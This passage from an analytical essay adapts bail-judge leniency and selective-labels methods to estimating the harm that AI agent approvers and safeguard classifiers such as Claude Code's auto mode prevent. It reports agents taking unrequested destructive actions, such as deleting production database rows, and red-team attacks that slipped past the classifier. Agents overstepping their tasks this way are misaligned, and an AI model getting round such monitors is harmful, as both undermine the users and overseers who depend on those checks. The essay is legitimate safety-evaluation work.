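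The researchers trained a model on age, the current charge and the defendant's criminal record, including earlier failures to appear. They set aside 203,338 cases for a final check, trained the model on 80% of the rest and measured its performance on the remaining 20%. Before using contraction, they found that judges had released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, for whom the model predicted a crime rate of 62.6%. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear. Contraction can find an improvement only where the lenient decision-maker has let through cases like these, which turned out badly and which a model can identify in advance.

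Which judge heard a case depended largely on who was working that day, so the researchers compared judges only within the same borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week. They used the 577 groups that had at least five judges, which averaged 909 cases and about 13 judges each, and divided the judges in each group into fifths by leniency. Starting from the most lenient fifth rather than the single most lenient judge provides more cases and reduces the risk of picking a judge who looks lenient only because of a run of easy cases.

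The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The second most lenient fifth jailed more people, and crime was 9.9% lower. The researchers then took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released and "jailed" them on paper, in order of predicted risk, until the detention rate matched that of the second fifth. This would have reduced crime by 20.1%, about twice as much as the second fifth's decisions did.

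Averaged over all four stricter groups, the results compare with the most lenient fifth as follows:

| Who chooses the additional people to jail | Increase in detention rate | Fall in crime |
|---|---|---|
| The stricter judges | 13.0 percentage points | 18.7% |
| The model, matching the judges' fall in crime | 6.3 percentage points | 18.7% |
| The model, matching the judges' increase in detention | 13.0 percentage points | 32.9% |

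The stricter judges did worse because many of the additional people they jailed were not especially risky. The second fifth could have made all of its additional detentions by jailing everyone in the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third of those detentions came from that group. A strict approver of agent actions could likewise prevent more harm than a lenient one while choosing badly which actions to block, and the leniency ratio alone would not show that a better choice was available.

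The study's most quoted figures come from a simulation that doesn't use contraction. The version published in 2018 reports that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The abstract of the 2017 working paper gave 24.8% and 42.0%. This simulation re-ranks all defendants, so it releases some people whom judges had jailed. The researchers estimated what those people would have done from the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. The gang tattoo example shows how that step can go wrong, and contraction avoids it. The contraction results are therefore firmer evidence that the model ranks defendants better than judges do, although they cover a narrower range of policies.

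### Do lenient approvers have better information?

Even if every number in the contraction table is correct, the model may not be the reason for the combined rule's good results. The rule includes the lenient approver's own blocks, and lenient approvers may be unusually good at using unrecorded information to spot the few really dangerous cases. Perhaps they can be lenient about everything else because they have this skill.

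In the agent example, suppose A reads the conversation carefully and the 500 actions A blocked would have caused 100 harms. A less perceptive approver who also blocked 500 actions might have stopped only 75 of those harms, letting 145 through instead of 120. The additional 25 look innocent in the log, so the model gives them low scores. It still removes 80 harms, which leaves 65, compared with B's 70. The model's apparent advantage over B falls from 30 harms to 5, and the other 25 were due to A.

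Kleinberg and colleagues raised this worry and reported evidence that the most lenient judges had no such special ability. Two of their broader checks are also relevant. As described in the opening section, a rule that imitated judges' usual decisions from recorded information alone did better than the judges. They also repeated the simulation that re-ranks all defendants, this time with fairly extreme assumptions about how much unrecorded factors mattered, and got qualitatively similar results.

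These checks make the objection less plausible for New York but don't rule it out. The first concerns judges in general, and a group could use unrecorded information badly on average even if a few of its members used it well. The second supports the direction of the result more than its size, and it tests the simulation rather than contraction. Neither is much evidence about people who approve agent actions. A bail judge meets a stranger for a short hearing and may be misled by the defendant's manner or clothes. A user who gets a permission prompt often knows which folder matters and what the task was meant to achieve, which is probably more useful than knowing how a defendant looks.

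A company with several lenient approvers can check for this problem by starting the contraction from each of them in turn. If about 40 harms per 10,000 assigned actions remain at an 85% approval rate whichever approver comes first, the choice of starting point makes little difference. If 40 remain after starting from one approver and 65 after starting from another, the approver with 40 is contributing something that the model can't replace.

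The objection matters less if A is software. New York couldn't send every defendant to its most lenient judges, so it mattered whether the model would work as well with its other judges, but a company can run the same classifier on every action. As long as A keeps screening actions before the model does, the estimate of 40 harms is right for the combined system, regardless of which component is responsible for the result.

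### Small samples and low ceilings

Contraction uses outcomes from only the most lenient approver, so it discards most of the available outcomes when there are many approvers with few cases each. *Evaluating Decision Makers over Selectively Labelled Data* (Laine, Hyttinen and Mathioudakis, 2020) studied the consequences in simulations, where the true outcome of every case was known, including the refused ones. Each of the ten artificial datasets had 5,000 cases, divided at random among 50 decision-makers with leniency between 10% and 90%. Two equally important factors determined each case's risk. The decision-makers saw both, but the model under test was given only one.

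In the basic setting, contraction's estimates came close to the true failure rates. Two simpler methods did badly. One looked only at cases the decision-makers had allowed, and the other used those cases to predict the missing outcomes. This result supports contraction because the simulation included the kind of hidden information that makes the simpler methods fail.

Contraction's estimates varied a lot across datasets and types of decision-maker. Each decision-maker had only 100 cases, so one more bad outcome among the most lenient one's cases changed the estimated failure rate by a percentage point. When Laine and colleagues capped leniency at 50%, contraction could not evaluate rules that allowed more than half of the cases.

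Their alternative uses every decision-maker's cases to fit a statistical model of how recorded and unrecorded risk affect both decisions and outcomes, and then predicts the outcomes of refused cases. If a lenient decision-maker refuses a case that looks safe in the recorded data, for instance, the method can treat the refusal as evidence of unrecorded risk. It gave steadier estimates than contraction and also worked above the 50% ceiling, although its estimates became less accurate at the highest approval rates.

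That comparison probably makes the alternative look better than it is. The researchers generated the artificial cases from much the same kind of equations that their method then fitted, and nobody knows the right equations for agent actions. If the method's equations are wrong, it will still produce an estimate above the ceiling, and the log will contain no data to check it against. A company with a few automated approvers that each handle thousands of actions needs the extra precision less, and contraction is probably the safer choice for it.

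Even with a high ceiling, contraction may miss most of the really dangerous actions. Approvers of agent actions tend to be far more lenient than judges, so contraction could cover nearly all agent actions, but the dangerous ones may be concentrated in the 1% or 5% that even the most lenient approver blocks.

### Which agent safeguards could be compared this way?

A stricter rule is easiest to test when the classifier has an adjustable threshold. If the classifier gives every action a risk score and blocks those above 0.9, its log shows which actions scored between 0.7 and 0.9 and would also have been blocked at a threshold of 0.7. Because the stricter setting blocks everything the looser one does, testing it alone is the same as testing it in combination with the looser one.

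Claude Code's auto mode has a similar structure. Its quick first-stage filter passes suspicious actions to a slower second stage, which can clear them. The filter alone would have blocked everything that the full classifier blocks. At the error rates Anthropic measured, the second stage clears about 810 of every 10,000 harmless actions, and it presumably clears some harmful ones too. The cleared actions ran, so Anthropic could follow them up and count the harms that the filter alone would have prevented. This comparison doesn't require random assignment, because both rules apply to the same actions.

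People can also be the lenient approver. OpenAI tested its automated reviewer on requests that users had already approved. To turn this test into a contraction, OpenAI would only need to count the harms among the requests that the reviewer would have refused. The same approach would work for permission rules that users write in advance, which tend to allow more overreaching actions than an automatic mode does. A company could run an automatic classifier over the actions that the rules allowed and count how many of the resulting harms it would have stopped.

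Settings that differ between companies are less suitable. A company that lets its agent delete records without asking can count how many harms a ban on deletions would have prevented. It can't compare that count with harm at another company that already has such a ban, because the two companies probably use their agents for different work.

Contraction cannot evaluate a safeguard that rewrites commands, because the log has no outcome for the rewritten version. It also cannot evaluate a looser safeguard from a stricter one's log. To learn whether auto mode blocks too much, Anthropic would need outcomes from a more lenient approver on similar actions. Users who click through permission prompts by hand are an obvious candidate, since most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment let a plainly dangerous command pass.

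## What can be said about actions that every approver blocks?

Approver A, the most lenient in the invented example, blocked 500 of its 10,000 actions. If B and C would have blocked those actions too, the logs contain no outcomes for similar actions, and neither the leniency ratio nor contraction can estimate what the blocked actions would have done. They may be the most dangerous actions the agent proposed, or A may have misread many of them. The company can calculate the least and the most harm they could have caused, but it can narrow that range only by making assumptions about them.

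### The range without further assumptions

The actions A allowed caused 120 harms. The harm rate across all 10,000 actions would be 1.2% if none of the 500 blocked actions would have caused harm, and 6.2% (620 harms) if all of them would have. Because actions were assigned to approvers at random, A's actions are representative, so the same limits apply to everything the agent proposes, apart from chance variation.

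Each approver's log gives limits of this kind. The lower limit is harm per assigned action, and the upper limit adds the share of actions that the approver blocked:

| Approver | Lower limit | Share blocked | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2% | 5% | 6.2% |
| B | 0.7% | 15% | 15.7% |
| C | 0.5% | 25% | 25.5% |

Chen and colleagues prove that the tightest limits obtainable from several decision-makers are the highest of the lower limits and the lowest of the upper limits. The data cannot exclude any value in between. Here both limits come from A, so the logs of B and C do not narrow the range.

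A stricter approver can still help if it is more lenient about one kind of action. Suppose each pile contains 1,000 emails, 200 of A's 500 blocks are emails, and B blocks only 50 emails. If the company takes the limits for emails from B's log and for everything else from A's, the share of actions with unknown outcomes falls from 5% to 3.5%.

Outside knowledge can also narrow the range. If the company were sure that no kind of action does harm more than half the time, at most 250 of A's blocked actions would have done harm, and the upper limit would fall to 3.7%. That assumption would be hard to defend for a command that deletes a live database. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues made no such assumption and let the risk of an unseen case lie anywhere from 0 to 1.

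The gap between an approver's two limits always equals the share of actions it blocks. Because harm is rare in the example, a gap of five percentage points makes the upper limit five times the lower one. For the upper limit to be at most twice the lower one, A would have to block no more than about 1.2% of actions.

### Extrapolating to full approval

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) examines whether judges in New York City released white defendants more often than Black defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be arrested again. This required estimating a similar unknown, the rate of such misconduct in each group if judges had released everyone, including the defendants they detained.

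Arnold and colleagues start from an imaginary "supremely lenient" judge who releases practically every defendant. If cases are assigned to judges at random, this judge's defendants are typical, and nearly all of their outcomes are on record. Their misconduct rate would therefore be close to the average for all defendants. New York had no such judge, but it had many with high release rates. The researchers plotted the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against that judge's release rate, fitted a curve, and read off its value at a release rate of 100%.

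The data covered 595,186 cases and 268 judges between November 2008 and November 2013. Judges released 73% of the defendants. The researchers adjusted for the court and the time of the hearing, since assignment was close to random only within those groups, and fitted three kinds of curve:

| Fitted curve | Average risk, white defendants | Average risk, Black defendants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
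| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 6.2 points |
| Quadratic | 31.9% | 39.4% | 7.5 points |
| Local linear (relies mostly on the most lenient judges) | 34.6% | 43.6% | 9.0 points |

The choice of curve moves each average by about three or four percentage points, much less than the width of the range without a curve, which runs from 20.4% to 43.7% for white defendants and from 23.1% to 53.6% for Black defendants. The choice still affects the conclusion somewhat. White defendants were 6.8 percentage points more likely to be released, and unequal treatment of equally risky people accounts for 79% of that gap under the first two curves and 62% under the third.

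#### What the curve assumes

This method does not require judges to rank defendants in the same order. Arnold and colleagues illustrate why with a simple model, in which

misconduct rate among released defendants = μ − λ × (1 − κ) / 2

Here μ is the average risk of all defendants and κ is the judge's release rate. λ, which measures the judge's skill, is the increase in risk from the defendant the judge considers safest to the one the judge considers most dangerous. Judges may differ in λ, but at κ = 1 the last term disappears and the formula gives μ for every judge. If lenient and strict judges are equally skilled on average, the points scatter around a straight line that ends at μ. If skill changes steadily with leniency, they scatter around a quadratic curve.

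The model also assumes that risk rises at a constant rate through each judge's ranking, so it does not allow for a small group at the far end that is vastly more dangerous than everyone else.

Arnold and colleagues tested their curves on predicted misconduct, which they could calculate from recorded characteristics for all defendants, including those detained. They extrapolated from the predictions for released defendants alone and compared the results with the true average predictions. The results were close. With the local linear curve, the 95% confidence interval contained the true average for Black defendants and narrowly missed the one for white defendants.

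A company could run the same check on its agent's actions. In the earlier example, 20% of all assigned actions are delete commands, and A allows 90% of them while B allows 60%. For every 10,000 actions assigned to each approver, 1,800 deletions run under A and 1,200 under B. Extending the line through A's and B's results to full approval predicts 2,100 deletions, and the true number is 2,000. This is close, but the same method could still be badly wrong about how many of those deletions would destroy something.

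#### The curve in the agent example

For approvers A, B and C, the company can plot harm per assigned action instead of harm per allowed action. The two are the same at full approval, when every assigned action runs. Extending the straight line from B through A gives a harm rate of 1.45% for all actions, and a quadratic curve through A, B and C gives 1.56%. (With harm per allowed action on the vertical axis, the figures are 1.48% and 1.59%.)

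Extending the straight line means assuming that A's 500 blocked actions would do harm at the same 5% rate as the 1,000 actions between A and B, which implies 25 further harms. The quadratic curve implies 36, because it continues the rise in the harm rate between the earlier pairs, from 2% to 5%, up to about 7%.

Both estimates are near the bottom of the range from 1.2% to 6.2%, and both could be far too low. Approvers who disagree about borderline cases may all recognise and block a command that would wipe a customer database. If 300 of the 500 blocked actions would have done harm, the true rate would be 4.2%, almost three times what either curve gives, but the logs of A, B and C would be the same.

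New York was better suited to extrapolation in this respect because misconduct was common there. About 27% of released white defendants and 33% of released Black defendants missed court or were arrested again. Even if every detained defendant would have done the same, the detained could have been at most about four times as risky as the released. By contrast, the actions that A blocked could be up to 79 times as risky as the ones it allowed.

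#### Error rates of a new safeguard

Extrapolation can also evaluate rules that contraction cannot, such as one that would allow some of what A blocks. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) used extrapolation to evaluate an algorithm that recommends which defendants to release. The extrapolated share of defendants who would be recommended for release and then misbehave was 22.6% for white defendants and 21.3% for Black defendants. The algorithm's miss rate is this share divided by each group's average risk. It would have released about 65% of the white defendants who would misbehave (22.6 / 34.6) and 49% of the Black defendants who would (21.3 / 43.6).

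A company could use the same method to estimate what share of all harmful actions a new classifier would let through. It would need random assignment of actions to approvers, outcomes for the actions that ran, and the new classifier's output for every logged action, including blocked ones. The estimate would depend on two fitted curves instead of one.

### Judges who override an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used extrapolation to study whether people improve on an automated recommendation when they overrule it, a question that also comes up with agents. In a large mid-Atlantic city, bail judges saw an algorithm's risk score and its advice to release or detain, and could ignore both. They detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained.

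A fair comparison has to hold the release rate fixed, since a judge who releases fewer people will usually see less misconduct. Angelova and colleagues therefore asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm alone had released defendants at each judge's own rate. Some of the people it would have released were in jail, so their outcomes were missing. To account for them, the researchers took all defendants below a given risk score, plotted the judges' release and misconduct rates within that group, and extrapolated to a judge who would release the whole group. They repeated this for a series of scores.

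The sample had 37,855 cases and 62 judges. By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than releasing people at random would have. On average, the judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm apparently did so because they made good use of information it didn't have. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% and 10% in the published article.

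These results depend heavily on the extrapolation. When the researchers assumed only that somewhere between none and all of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

The estimates for full release also imply, surprisingly, that the people in jail were safer than the people whom judges released. Among released defendants, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again, but the straight line puts the rate at 14.7% if everyone were released, and a local linear curve puts it at 13.5%. Judges released 83% of defendants, so by a rough calculation the straight line implies that about 9% of the detained would have misbehaved, and the local linear curve implies about 2%.

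The judges may really have been that bad at choosing whom to detain. But a 1.2-point difference between two reasonable curves becomes a seven-point difference for the detained, because they are only 17% of the total and any error in the overall average falls entirely on their estimate. The standard error of the straight-line estimate also grows, from one point to about six. With an approver who blocks 5% of actions, errors grow twentyfold. A company that wants to know how dangerous its blocked actions were, and not just the average over all actions, should expect a very imprecise answer.

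The approach of Angelova and colleagues is more promising for actions with low risk scores. Approvers probably allow nearly all of these, so a company would need to extrapolate only a little and could learn whether people who block them anyway are usually right. Even lenient approvers may block most of the highest-scoring actions, so the curve would have to extend far beyond the data.

### When the leniency ratio holds for every action

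Chen and colleagues ask when several decision-makers would reveal the average risk of all cases exactly, with no curve to choose. Leaving out recorded features for the moment, their formula is

harm rate of all actions = Cov(Y, Z) / Cov(D, Z)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. As before, Z is the approver, D is whether the action ran and Y is observed harm. With two approvers, this is the leniency ratio again. The question is therefore when the harm rate of marginal actions equals the harm rate of all actions.

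To see the condition, let U stand for everything relevant about an action that the log does not record. Write g(U) for the difference between A's and B's chances of allowing an action with features U, and h(U) for the chance that such an action would do harm. The extra harm under A is the average of g(U) × h(U), and the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance:

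H_A − H_B = (p_A − p_B) × (average of h) + Cov(g(U), h(U))

Dividing by the leniency gap gives

leniency ratio = (average of h) + Cov(g(U), h(U)) / (p_A − p_B)

The ratio equals the harm rate of all actions only if the covariance is zero. In words, A's extra leniency must be unrelated to how dangerous the action is. Chen and colleagues state the condition for any number of decision-makers and within each set of recorded features X:

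Cov( Cov(D, Z | X, U), P(Y* = 1 | X, U) | X ) = 0

They show that the formula is correct if this condition holds and wrong if it doesn't.

The condition fails in the agent example. The ratio is 5% for A and B but 2% for B and C, and they cannot both be the harm rate of all actions. A 5% harm rate would also mean 500 harms per 10,000 actions. Only 120 occurred among the actions A allowed, so 380 of the 500 actions A blocked would have to be harmful. That is possible, but the logs contain no evidence for it.

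Chen and colleagues give three situations in which the condition would hold:

- The recorded data contain everything that helps to predict the outcome.
- The hidden factors that influence decisions are unrelated to the hidden factors that influence outcomes.
- Every decision-maker responds to the hidden factors in the same way, and the more lenient ones simply add a fixed amount to the chance of approval.

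They consider such restrictions too strong for most real settings, and the same seems true of agent approval. Under the third, A would be ten percentage points more likely than B to allow any action, whether it deletes a scratch file or a production database, so there could be no action that both always block. The first doesn't help with such actions either. If the log records what makes every approver block a certain type of action, the formula for that type divides zero by zero, because nobody allows any action of that type.

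Without the condition, only the upper and lower limits remain, but they can still help train a classifier. Chen and colleagues took 10,459 home loans with known repayment records, simulated ten loan officers, and hid the outcomes of the loans those officers refused. They trained one classifier using the exact formula and another to perform well in the worst case the limits allow. The second was more accurate, even in a simulation where the condition held. The researchers suggest this is because a ratio of covariances is hard to estimate well.

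### Treating agreement as an answer

Another way to fill the gap is to trust the approvers. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) starts from the idea that when experts all decide a type of case the same way, they probably know something. If every judge would jail a certain kind of defendant, a model can learn from each refusal to release such a defendant as if it were a bad outcome.

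For agent actions, the procedure would be as follows:

1. Train a model on the log to predict whether an action will be allowed.
2. Pick out the actions to which the model gives less than, say, a 5% chance of approval.
3. Keep only those for which the prediction reflects many approvers. To test this, estimate how much it would change if one approver's decisions counted for slightly more.
4. Label the remaining actions as harmful, use real outcomes for the actions that ran, and train a new risk model on both.

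The third step matters because approvers may specialise. If one person reviews all the database commands and always blocks them, the first model's confident predictions about database commands will rest on one person's opinion. Automated approvers make this problem worse, because a deterministic classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. The company should count such a classifier as one approver, however many actions it has reviewed.

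De-Arteaga and colleagues developed the idea for a child-abuse hotline, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The unseen cases there are the ones that workers consider safe, so the method assigns a low-risk label to calls that workers consistently dismiss. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* reports an early test on 83,311 referrals to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The extra labels made little difference to overall accuracy, mainly because there were few calls that workers were almost certain to dismiss. In a second test with partly invented outcomes, a model trained only on observed outcomes did badly on the confidently dismissed calls, and adding the labels corrected this. However, the researchers had constructed those outcomes so that the confident workers were right. The test therefore shows that a model can learn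 from correct expert judgments, but it doesn't show that real experts' confident judgments are correct.

The method assumes that agreement means correctness, and De-Arteaga and colleagues state that decision data cannot test this. The method can withstand some kinds of bias. If approvers block one team's actions more often than another's, without blocking nearly all of them, those actions never reach the 5% threshold. If only one or two approvers are biased, the third step should detect it. If all the approvers share an error, it passes every check and the new model learns it.

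In the example, the method would label all 500 of A's blocked actions as harmful if B and C consistently block them too. The harm rate would then be 6.2%, the top of the possible range. This counts every unanimous block as a prevented harm. Agreement makes that more plausible, because three people independently refusing to run a command is better evidence of danger than one person refusing.

But approvers of agent actions may often agree for reasons that have little to do with danger. The 2018 paper gives the example of bail defendants who are legally ineligible for release, as people arrested for murder may be in New Hampshire. All judges detain them because the law requires it, so the judges' agreement adds no evidence beyond what the lawmakers had. Company policy or a shared design can also make approvers agree. Three classifiers with the same conservative instructions as Anthropic's would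 presumably all stop an agent from deleting a job it had matched only by name, even when it had picked the right one.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest looking for warning signs by comparing how often the model predicts each decision for different groups of people. A company could similarly check whether its unanimous blocks cluster on one tool or one team. A cluster might mean that the approvers share a mistaken rule, or that the tool is dangerous. To tell which, someone who knows the systems would have to work out what some of the blocked actions would have done.

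## Are agent actions assigned to approvers as if at random?

Comparing approvers works only if which approver reviews an action is unrelated to how dangerous the action is. Bail courts come close to this because of how they schedule judges. Agent actions mostly aren't assigned this way, and often someone picks the approver with the action's danger in mind.

### Why researchers trust the assignment of judges

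In New York City, a supervising judge in each of the five county courthouses draws up a rota of day shifts (9 a.m. to 5 p.m.) and night shifts (5 p.m. to 1 a.m.). Arnold and colleagues explain that this rota is hard to exploit because police officers, prosecutors and defence lawyers are unlikely to know in advance which judge will hear a case. Most defendants come to court soon after their arrest, and a coordinator spreads the hearings evenly over the open courtrooms.

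Judges can ask for particular days or shifts, however, so Arnold and colleagues compared judges only within the same courtroom, shift, day of the week, month and year. One of these groups is the Wednesday night shift in Courtroom A of the Kings County courthouse in January 2012. That month had four Wednesdays, so the judge a defendant met depended on which of the four nights it was. The researchers dropped 191,647 cases, mostly because the case's group was too small or had only one judge.

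Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues call the variables that define these groups *necessary controls*, because every comparison has to include them. Researchers identify them by finding out how an institution assigns its cases. For example, the US patent office first sends each application to a unit of examiners who specialise in that technology. Many units then choose the examiner by the last digit of the application's serial number, and others give each new application to the first available examiner. It is therefore reasonable to compare examiners within one unit and year, but not to compare a software examiner with a chemistry examiner.

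### What a more dangerous queue does to the estimate

Suppose the random draw in the invented example breaks down, and B's queue becomes twice as dangerous as A's. B still allows 8,500 of 10,000 actions, but they now cause 140 harms instead of 70. The formula gives

(0.012 − 0.014) / 0.10 = −2%

An impossible result like this would at least warn the company. Smaller differences between the queues are harder to notice:

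| Danger of B's queue compared with A's | Harms under B | Estimated harm rate of marginal actions |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 35 | 8.5% |
| Equal | 70 | 5% |
| 1.2 times | 84 | 3.6% |
| 1.5 times | 105 | 1.5% |
| Twice | 140 | −2% |

The marginal actions in A's pile have a true harm rate of 5% in every row. Only the last row looks suspicious.

The formula is this sensitive because it divides by the leniency gap. If the actions that both approvers would allow are more harmful in B's queue by an amount δ, the estimate is too low by

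δ × p_B / (p_A − p_B)

In the example, a difference of δ between the queues would shift the estimate by 8.5 × δ. The multiplier grows as approvers become more lenient and more alike. With leniencies of 99% and 97%, it is 48.5, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points would shift the estimate by almost five points.

### Checking balance

If actions are assigned to approvers at random, each approver should get a similar mix of actions, as measured by everything the log recorded before the decision. Researchers call this *balance*. Arnold and colleagues tested whether the recorded characteristics of defendants and their cases predicted how lenient a judge they got, within the groups described above. For white defendants, there was a 30% probability that chance alone would produce an imbalance at least as large as the one observed. For Black defendants, the probability was 10%. Both results pass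 the test at the usual 5% cutoff, though the second is closer to failing.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend a version of this check that also shows how much an imbalance matters. The analyst puts a characteristic into the leniency formula in place of the outcome. They did this for eight characteristics of patent applications, and seven showed no statistically significant imbalance at the 5% level. One significant imbalance is not alarming, because eight independent tests at that level have about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm. The imbalances were also typically about a tenth of the size of the estimated effects of getting a patent.

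A company could score the risk of every proposed action before anyone reviews it, and use that score as the characteristic. In an invented example, the average predicted harm rate is 1.40% in A's pile and 1.45% in B's. Dividing the difference of −0.05 percentage points by the leniency gap of 0.10 gives −0.5 points, so an estimate of 5% may be about half a point too low. These averages must include blocked actions, as harm per assigned action does. With millions of actions, even trivial imbalances become statistically significant, so the size of an imbalance is then a better guide than its significance.

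Balance checks sometimes fail. In *How Eviction Court Governs*, Papamichalis and Ruane (2026) examined 54,273 residential eviction cases in Philadelphia with an identified judge. Within broad groups of cases, the judges' caseloads differed too much. Narrower groups made the caseloads more comparable but left far fewer cases to study. They therefore described how outcomes differed between judges without claiming that the judges caused the differences. Stevenson and the Dobbie study found bail assignment in Philadelphia good enough to use, so researchers can infer little about one court's rota from another's, even in the same city.

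Passing a balance check doesn't prove independence, since the check covers only recorded characteristics. An engineer who has a bad feeling about a job may ask the most careful colleague to review it, and that feeling won't appear in any log.

### Users who approve their own agents

When a developer runs a coding agent and answers its permission prompts, the agent's actions can go only to the person who set the task. Suppose a database administrator allows 99% of actions and a web designer allows 90%. The administrator's agent may cause more harm because the administrator is more lenient, or because the agent works on databases. Comparing actions within one user doesn't separate these explanations, because each user has only one approver.

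An analyst might instead try to use day-to-day changes in one person's strictness. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they oversee agents and then surveyed 115 more. How closely people checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. Most of these are closely tied to the danger of the action. Time pressure looks more promising, since a deadline could make someone approve an action they would otherwise have questioned, but a deadline probably also changes what people ask their agents to do.

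### Users who choose a permission mode

Many users can switch between approving actions themselves and letting a classifier decide. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how engineers at three companies make this choice. Chad Kunsman at Gusto leaves auto mode when a session involves production infrastructure, and checks each tool call by hand. Kai Zhou at Nuro uses auto mode for all coding but returns to manual review when Claude comments on other people's code. Anthropic also recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Sessions with manual approval are therefore likely to include a larger share of dangerous work.

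How actions are assigned to approvers matters for the main real-world comparison of manual approval and auto mode that Anthropic has published. Anthropic looked at Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 0 meant a reversible change to local files, 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. Harmful actions of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Manual sessions did worse at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

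Differences in the work could produce this gap even if both kinds of approver were equally good. Suppose that, in both modes, 10% of flagged sessions that touch production systems contain serious harm, compared with 1% of other flagged sessions. If 59% of the manual sessions and 16% of the auto sessions touched production, the overall rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. These shares are invented, and such a large difference may be unlikely. Anthropic could check by comparing manual with auto sessions separately for those that touch production and those that don't.

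The rates also cover only flagged sessions, so the mode with the lower rate could still have more harmful sessions overall. For example, if each mode had 100,000 sessions and the pipeline flagged 1,000 of the manual ones, a rate of 6.3% would mean 63 sessions with serious harm. If it flagged 3,000 of the auto ones, perhaps because they run for longer, a rate of 2.4% would mean 72. Anthropic reports neither the total number of sessions in each mode nor what triggers a flag.

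The result is still some evidence in favour of auto mode, because a gap this large would be surprising if the classifier had been letting through far more serious harm than users do. It also agrees with Anthropic's controlled experiment on paid testers. But it doesn't show that switching a given session from manual approval to auto mode would cut serious harm by more than half. A leniency ratio can't be calculated from it either, because that would require knowing how many actions each mode reviewed and how many it allowed.

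### Was the change of default a natural experiment?

Anthropic changed the default mode for individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. Enterprise customers and people who reach Claude through cloud providers were due to follow within about a month. The date did not depend on what any particular user was working on that day, so the change provides much better evidence than users' own choices of mode.

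An analyst could compare the change in harm on the affected plans with the change among enterprise customers over the same weeks. Users who had pinned a default kept it, and others who had set one might see a prompt asking whether to switch. Enterprise administrators could also turn auto mode on early. The comparison has to include every account on a plan, whichever mode its user ended up in. Sorting accounts by the mode they used would bring back the original problem, because people who reject the new default may do riskier work.

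Dividing the difference in harm by the difference in the share of actions allowed would then give a leniency ratio for the accounts that the default actually moved. This works only if the two groups of customers would otherwise have changed in the same way. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had already written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. If it grew faster on individual plans than in enterprises, harm could have diverged even without the new default. An analyst should check whether the two groups changed in parallel in the months before August. Because 14 August was a Friday, it would be better to compare full weeks than the days immediately before and after.

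Other things changed around the same time. On 7 August, Anthropic stopped charging individual and team customers for the classifier's use of the model, which may have led some of them to adopt auto mode a week early. Anthropic had also been strengthening the classifier, partly with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that designed attacks to get past it. The classifier's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%, so auto mode in the summer may have been a different approver from auto mode in the spring.

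Users probably changed their behaviour too. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default, and Zhou described starting an agent at 10 p.m. and having it work until 5 a.m. People who can leave an agent alone overnight may give it larger and riskier tasks.

The change of default could therefore show how the whole package affected harm, which is useful for a company deciding whether to make the same change. It is weaker evidence about how dangerous the blocked actions were. Anthropic's announcement came before the change, so it contains no results. The evidence would have been much better if Anthropic had switched a random tenth of accounts a month early, because those accounts and the rest would have had the same prices, the same classifier and similar users.

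### Experts, queues and rotas

Companies that assign reviewers centrally often start with expertise. *PR review SLA*, a page in the handbook of the software company Activepieces, describes one such process. When someone proposes a code change, GitHub, which hosts the company's code, requests a review from the team that owns the affected files. For example, the platform team owns the critical code that runs customers' workflows. A rotation then picks one member of the owning team.

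Routing code changes to a team and then to one of its members resembles how the patent office assigns applications to examiners. Comparing a platform reviewer with someone from another team would confuse differences between the reviewers with differences in the code they see, but two members of the platform team should get similar changes. A company that routed agent actions this way could compare approvers within the same team and period. It would learn nothing from a team with only one approver, and the most dangerous actions may well go to a single specialist.

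Some actions go to a shared queue instead. Before auto mode existed, Zhou built a prototype in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to Slack for a person to review. If several people watch the channel, whoever responds first becomes the approver. Confident engineers may then take the alarming requests while their colleagues wait for easier ones. A queue that gives the oldest request to the next free person, with no skipping, is closer to the patent office's first-available rule. Even then, careful approvers take longer over each request and handle fewer during busy periods, so the company should compare approvers only within the same hours.

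With an on-call rota, one person handles everything that arrives during a shift, much as a bail judge does. The company again needs to compare approvers at similar times of day and on the same days of the week. It should also check whether people time their work around who is on duty. Users who know that a lenient colleague is on duty tomorrow may delay a risky job, and managers may schedule a database migration for a night when their most experienced engineer is working. New York's defendants and police have much less control over timing.

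A rota also assigns approvers to whole shifts rather than to individual actions. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues advise researchers to calculate uncertainty at the level of assignment, and give the example of a doctor who treats every patient in a shift. If one migration goes wrong and causes 40 harms in a night, all 40 count against the approver on duty. An analyst who treated them as independent events would be far too confident that this approver was worse than the others.

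### Automatic rotation

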